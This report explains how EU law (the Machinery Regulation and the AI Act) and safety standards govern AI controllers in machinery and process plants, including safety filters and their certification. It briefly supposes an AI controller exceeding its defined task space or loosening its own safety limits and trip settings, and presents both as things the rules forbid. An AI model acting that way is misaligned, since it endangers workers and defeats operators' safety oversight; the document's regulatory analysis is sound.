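The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and binds manufacturers in every member state. It defines machinery, roughly, as an assembly of linked parts with a drive system and at least one moving part. Conveyor lines and robot arms clearly qualify, and a pump that fills a storage tank can, but the tank alone does not. A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. The regulation excludes machinery for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety, which leaves that equipment to nuclear rules.

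Three requirements concern control systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy:

1. The control system must not cause the machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
2. It must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs safety functions. The manufacturer has to keep the data for a year, so that it can demonstrate compliance if an authority asks.
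3. It must be "possible at all times to correct the machinery or related product" to maintain its inherent safety.

The first requirement sets a boundary that must hold during operation, but manufacturers can choose how to enforce it. For a robot arm, they could use a mechanical stop, a safety filter or a proof about the network. A limit on movement space means little for a chemical process, where a tank can overflow without any machine leaving its permitted space. For a pump with an AI controller, "defined task" would have to cover overflow, and the requirement would be of little use unless the manufacturer defined the task in terms of levels and flows.

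Other requirements apply to all control systems, whether or not they learn. Manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. An AI therefore must not loosen its own limits. Protective devices must "not be easy to by-pass", a stop command must take priority over a start command, and losing the network connection must not create a hazard. A company that uses watchdogs, gives stops priority and blocks its AI's access to the trip settings already does much of this.

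The European Union also requires evidence before the machine goes on the market. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards that are foreseeable at that time as part of the machine's intended evolution. It is hard to predict what a neural network will have learned after two years, but a manufacturer could instead show that a fixed safety filter keeps the network's outputs within safe limits, whatever it learns. All these safety requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the design has to come as close to it as possible.

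A planned update may not trigger a new assessment. The regulation defines a substantial modification as one that the manufacturer did not foresee, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires extra protection. Monthly retraining that the manufacturer announced from the start would probably not meet the first condition, even if it greatly changed the controller, so the original risk assessment would have to cover all later versions.

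The term "self-evolving" adds to the uncertainty because the regulation does not define it. It could mean only systems that keep learning after installation, such as the neural network that Phan and colleagues retrained while its backup was in control. It could also include a network that learned its behaviour during development and no longer changes. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes considerable debate about the term and considers it far broader than many technologists would assume.

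The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires a third party to assess any safety component with self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A filter sold separately as software can itself be a safety component. A filter that is a fixed formula falls outside the rule for self-evolving components, but one with trained parameters, like the one Yin and colleagues tested, might not. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to use machine learning in the controller but keep the safety function conventional.

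### The AI Act and the change of July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets further duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it during use, interrupt it and bring it to a safe state. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible means. The act thus requires work before and during operation. It does not prescribe an automatic mechanism that blocks bad commands, and human oversight under Article 14 would not protect a tank whose operator has only seven seconds to react.

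These duties were originally going to apply directly to AI in machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, for products to which the act's main duties do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislators. These rules must also reflect the AI Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Authorities could then obtain some of the operating data that companies with AI in industrial control have not published.

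Many process plants will face more than one set of rules. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres stay on the list to which the AI Act applies directly. The act also treats AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its requirements on self-evolving behaviour |
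| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses, including safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products such as pressure equipment |
| By 2 August 2028 | The Commission's added requirements for high-risk AI in machinery |

The last two dates explain why the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the act as applying in part now and taking full effect in 2028. If a company puts a high-risk AI system on the market before the relevant date, the act generally covers that system only once its design changes significantly. A plant that keeps such a controller without significant design changes could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

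The 2026 regulation also changed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether an AI in a product can be high-risk. A component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. An AI used only for performance, automation or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose an AI saves energy by choosing the temperature of a pressurised reactor. A wrong choice could burst the vessel, but a working trip and a relief valve would normally prevent this. The definition does not specify whether to judge the AI with or without these safeguards. If regulators take them into account, companies with strong independent protection could avoid the act's duties for the AI itself. That would reward good safeguards, but there might be nobody checking how often the AI relies on them.

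Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion piece from August 2026, criticises the change for machinery as a "two-year limbo". Its example is a forklift that does not brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, and that keeps no record to explain the failure. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but the piece objects that standards cannot replace legal duties.

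The objection is partly right, because the Machinery Regulation does not yet have a counterpart to, for example, the AI Act's rules on training data. But its requirements on self-evolving behaviour and on recording safety decisions apply from January 2027, well before the delegated acts. The original timetable would have applied the AI Act's duties to products only from August 2027, so the delay is one year rather than two. The delay also affects pressure equipment. Moving machinery to the other list causes a longer gap only if the Commission misses its deadline, and Social Europe reports that the Commission has started work on the new rules.

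### Voluntary guidance for plants

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, advised plant operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, and include AI failures in their incident response plans. They also recommended continuous testing of the models, so the guidance covers both design time and runtime. The guidance is voluntary.

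The advice about people works only if the advice about thresholds is also followed, because operators react too slowly for many processes. CISA and its partners also note that regulators may require an audit trail of the AI's decisions even where one is hard to produce.

| Text | Evidence before operation | Enforcement during operation | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Required | Required for instrumented safety functions | Only through a contract, regulator or law |
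| TR 5469 | Describes methods | Describes monitoring and backup systems | No |
| TS 22440 series | Requirements in draft | Requirements in draft | No |
| Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment, sometimes by a third party as well | Required, by any suitable means | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management and testing | Human oversight; automatic backup optional | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
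| CISA's guidance | Recommended | Recommended | No |

### Could a safety filter count as risk reduction?

None of these texts lists safety filters as an accepted way to comply. Hess and colleagues argue that filters still fit two demands of the functional safety standards. Companies must show that they have reduced risk to an acceptable level, and guidance on AI recommends a mechanism that monitors the AI and intervenes. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not report a filter that an assessor has certified.

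The risk argument starts from the operating domain. The filter's proof shows that dangerous commands from the AI do not lead to harm as long as disturbances stay inside that domain. Engineers have to exclude disturbances outside the domain from operation or show that they are rare enough.

That second part can dominate the result. Suppose someone connects an unknown second inlet to the tank once in 500 years, and half of these cases injure a person. The filter's proof doesn't cover these cases, so they alone cause one injury in 1,000 years. If the acceptable rate is one injury in 10,000 years, a better filter would not help, and the company has to make such connections ten times rarer, perhaps by locking the inlet.

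A proof has other advantages for certification. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods, particularly for functions with higher SILs. A filter's safe set is also a precise statement that an assessor can examine. The safe set turns a sentence from the hazard analysis, such as "the tank must not overflow", into a condition that software checks every second.

However, a proof about commands does not give the filter a SIL. Suppose the level sensor misses a high level on 0.5% of demands, the computer fails on 0.1%, and the valve fails to close on 1%. The whole function then fails on about 1.6% of demands, even if the filter's mathematics is correct. That is a risk reduction factor of about 60, within SIL 1. To reach SIL 2, the company would need a better valve or a second one. It would also have to show that it developed the software carefully enough to avoid systematic failures.

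The credit a filter can receive also depends on where it runs. Under IEC 61511, a filter in the basic control system could be credited with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10. In the earlier example, the tank with its trip had one expected injury in 2,000 years. A filter credited with the full factor of 10 would extend this to 20,000 years, but only if it is independent of both the trip and the fault that led to the AI's bad command. A company could avoid the limit by building the filter into the safety instrumented system. This looks feasible for the tank's short formula, but it would be much harder for a predictive filter, since an assessor would have to accept an optimisation whose worst-case computing time is difficult to establish.

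Hess and colleagues acknowledge that a filter cannot identify the hazards or define the operating domain, so engineers still have to do and validate that work. They also acknowledge that engineers estimate the safe set from noisy data, so even its boundary may be known only with some probability. They discuss IEC 61508 and several road-vehicle standards but do not work through IEC 61511, whose rules on independence determine how much credit a process plant can claim.

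The largest open question is how much testing a proof can replace. They expect one proof could cover a whole class of similar situations, such as every outflow in a range, and so replace many separate tests. But they say someone still has to show that this works in practice and measure how much specification and testing work it saves compared with established procedures. The saving is likely to be clearest for a small process such as the tank, where an assessor could check the formula and then test the sensor, the valve and the delay.
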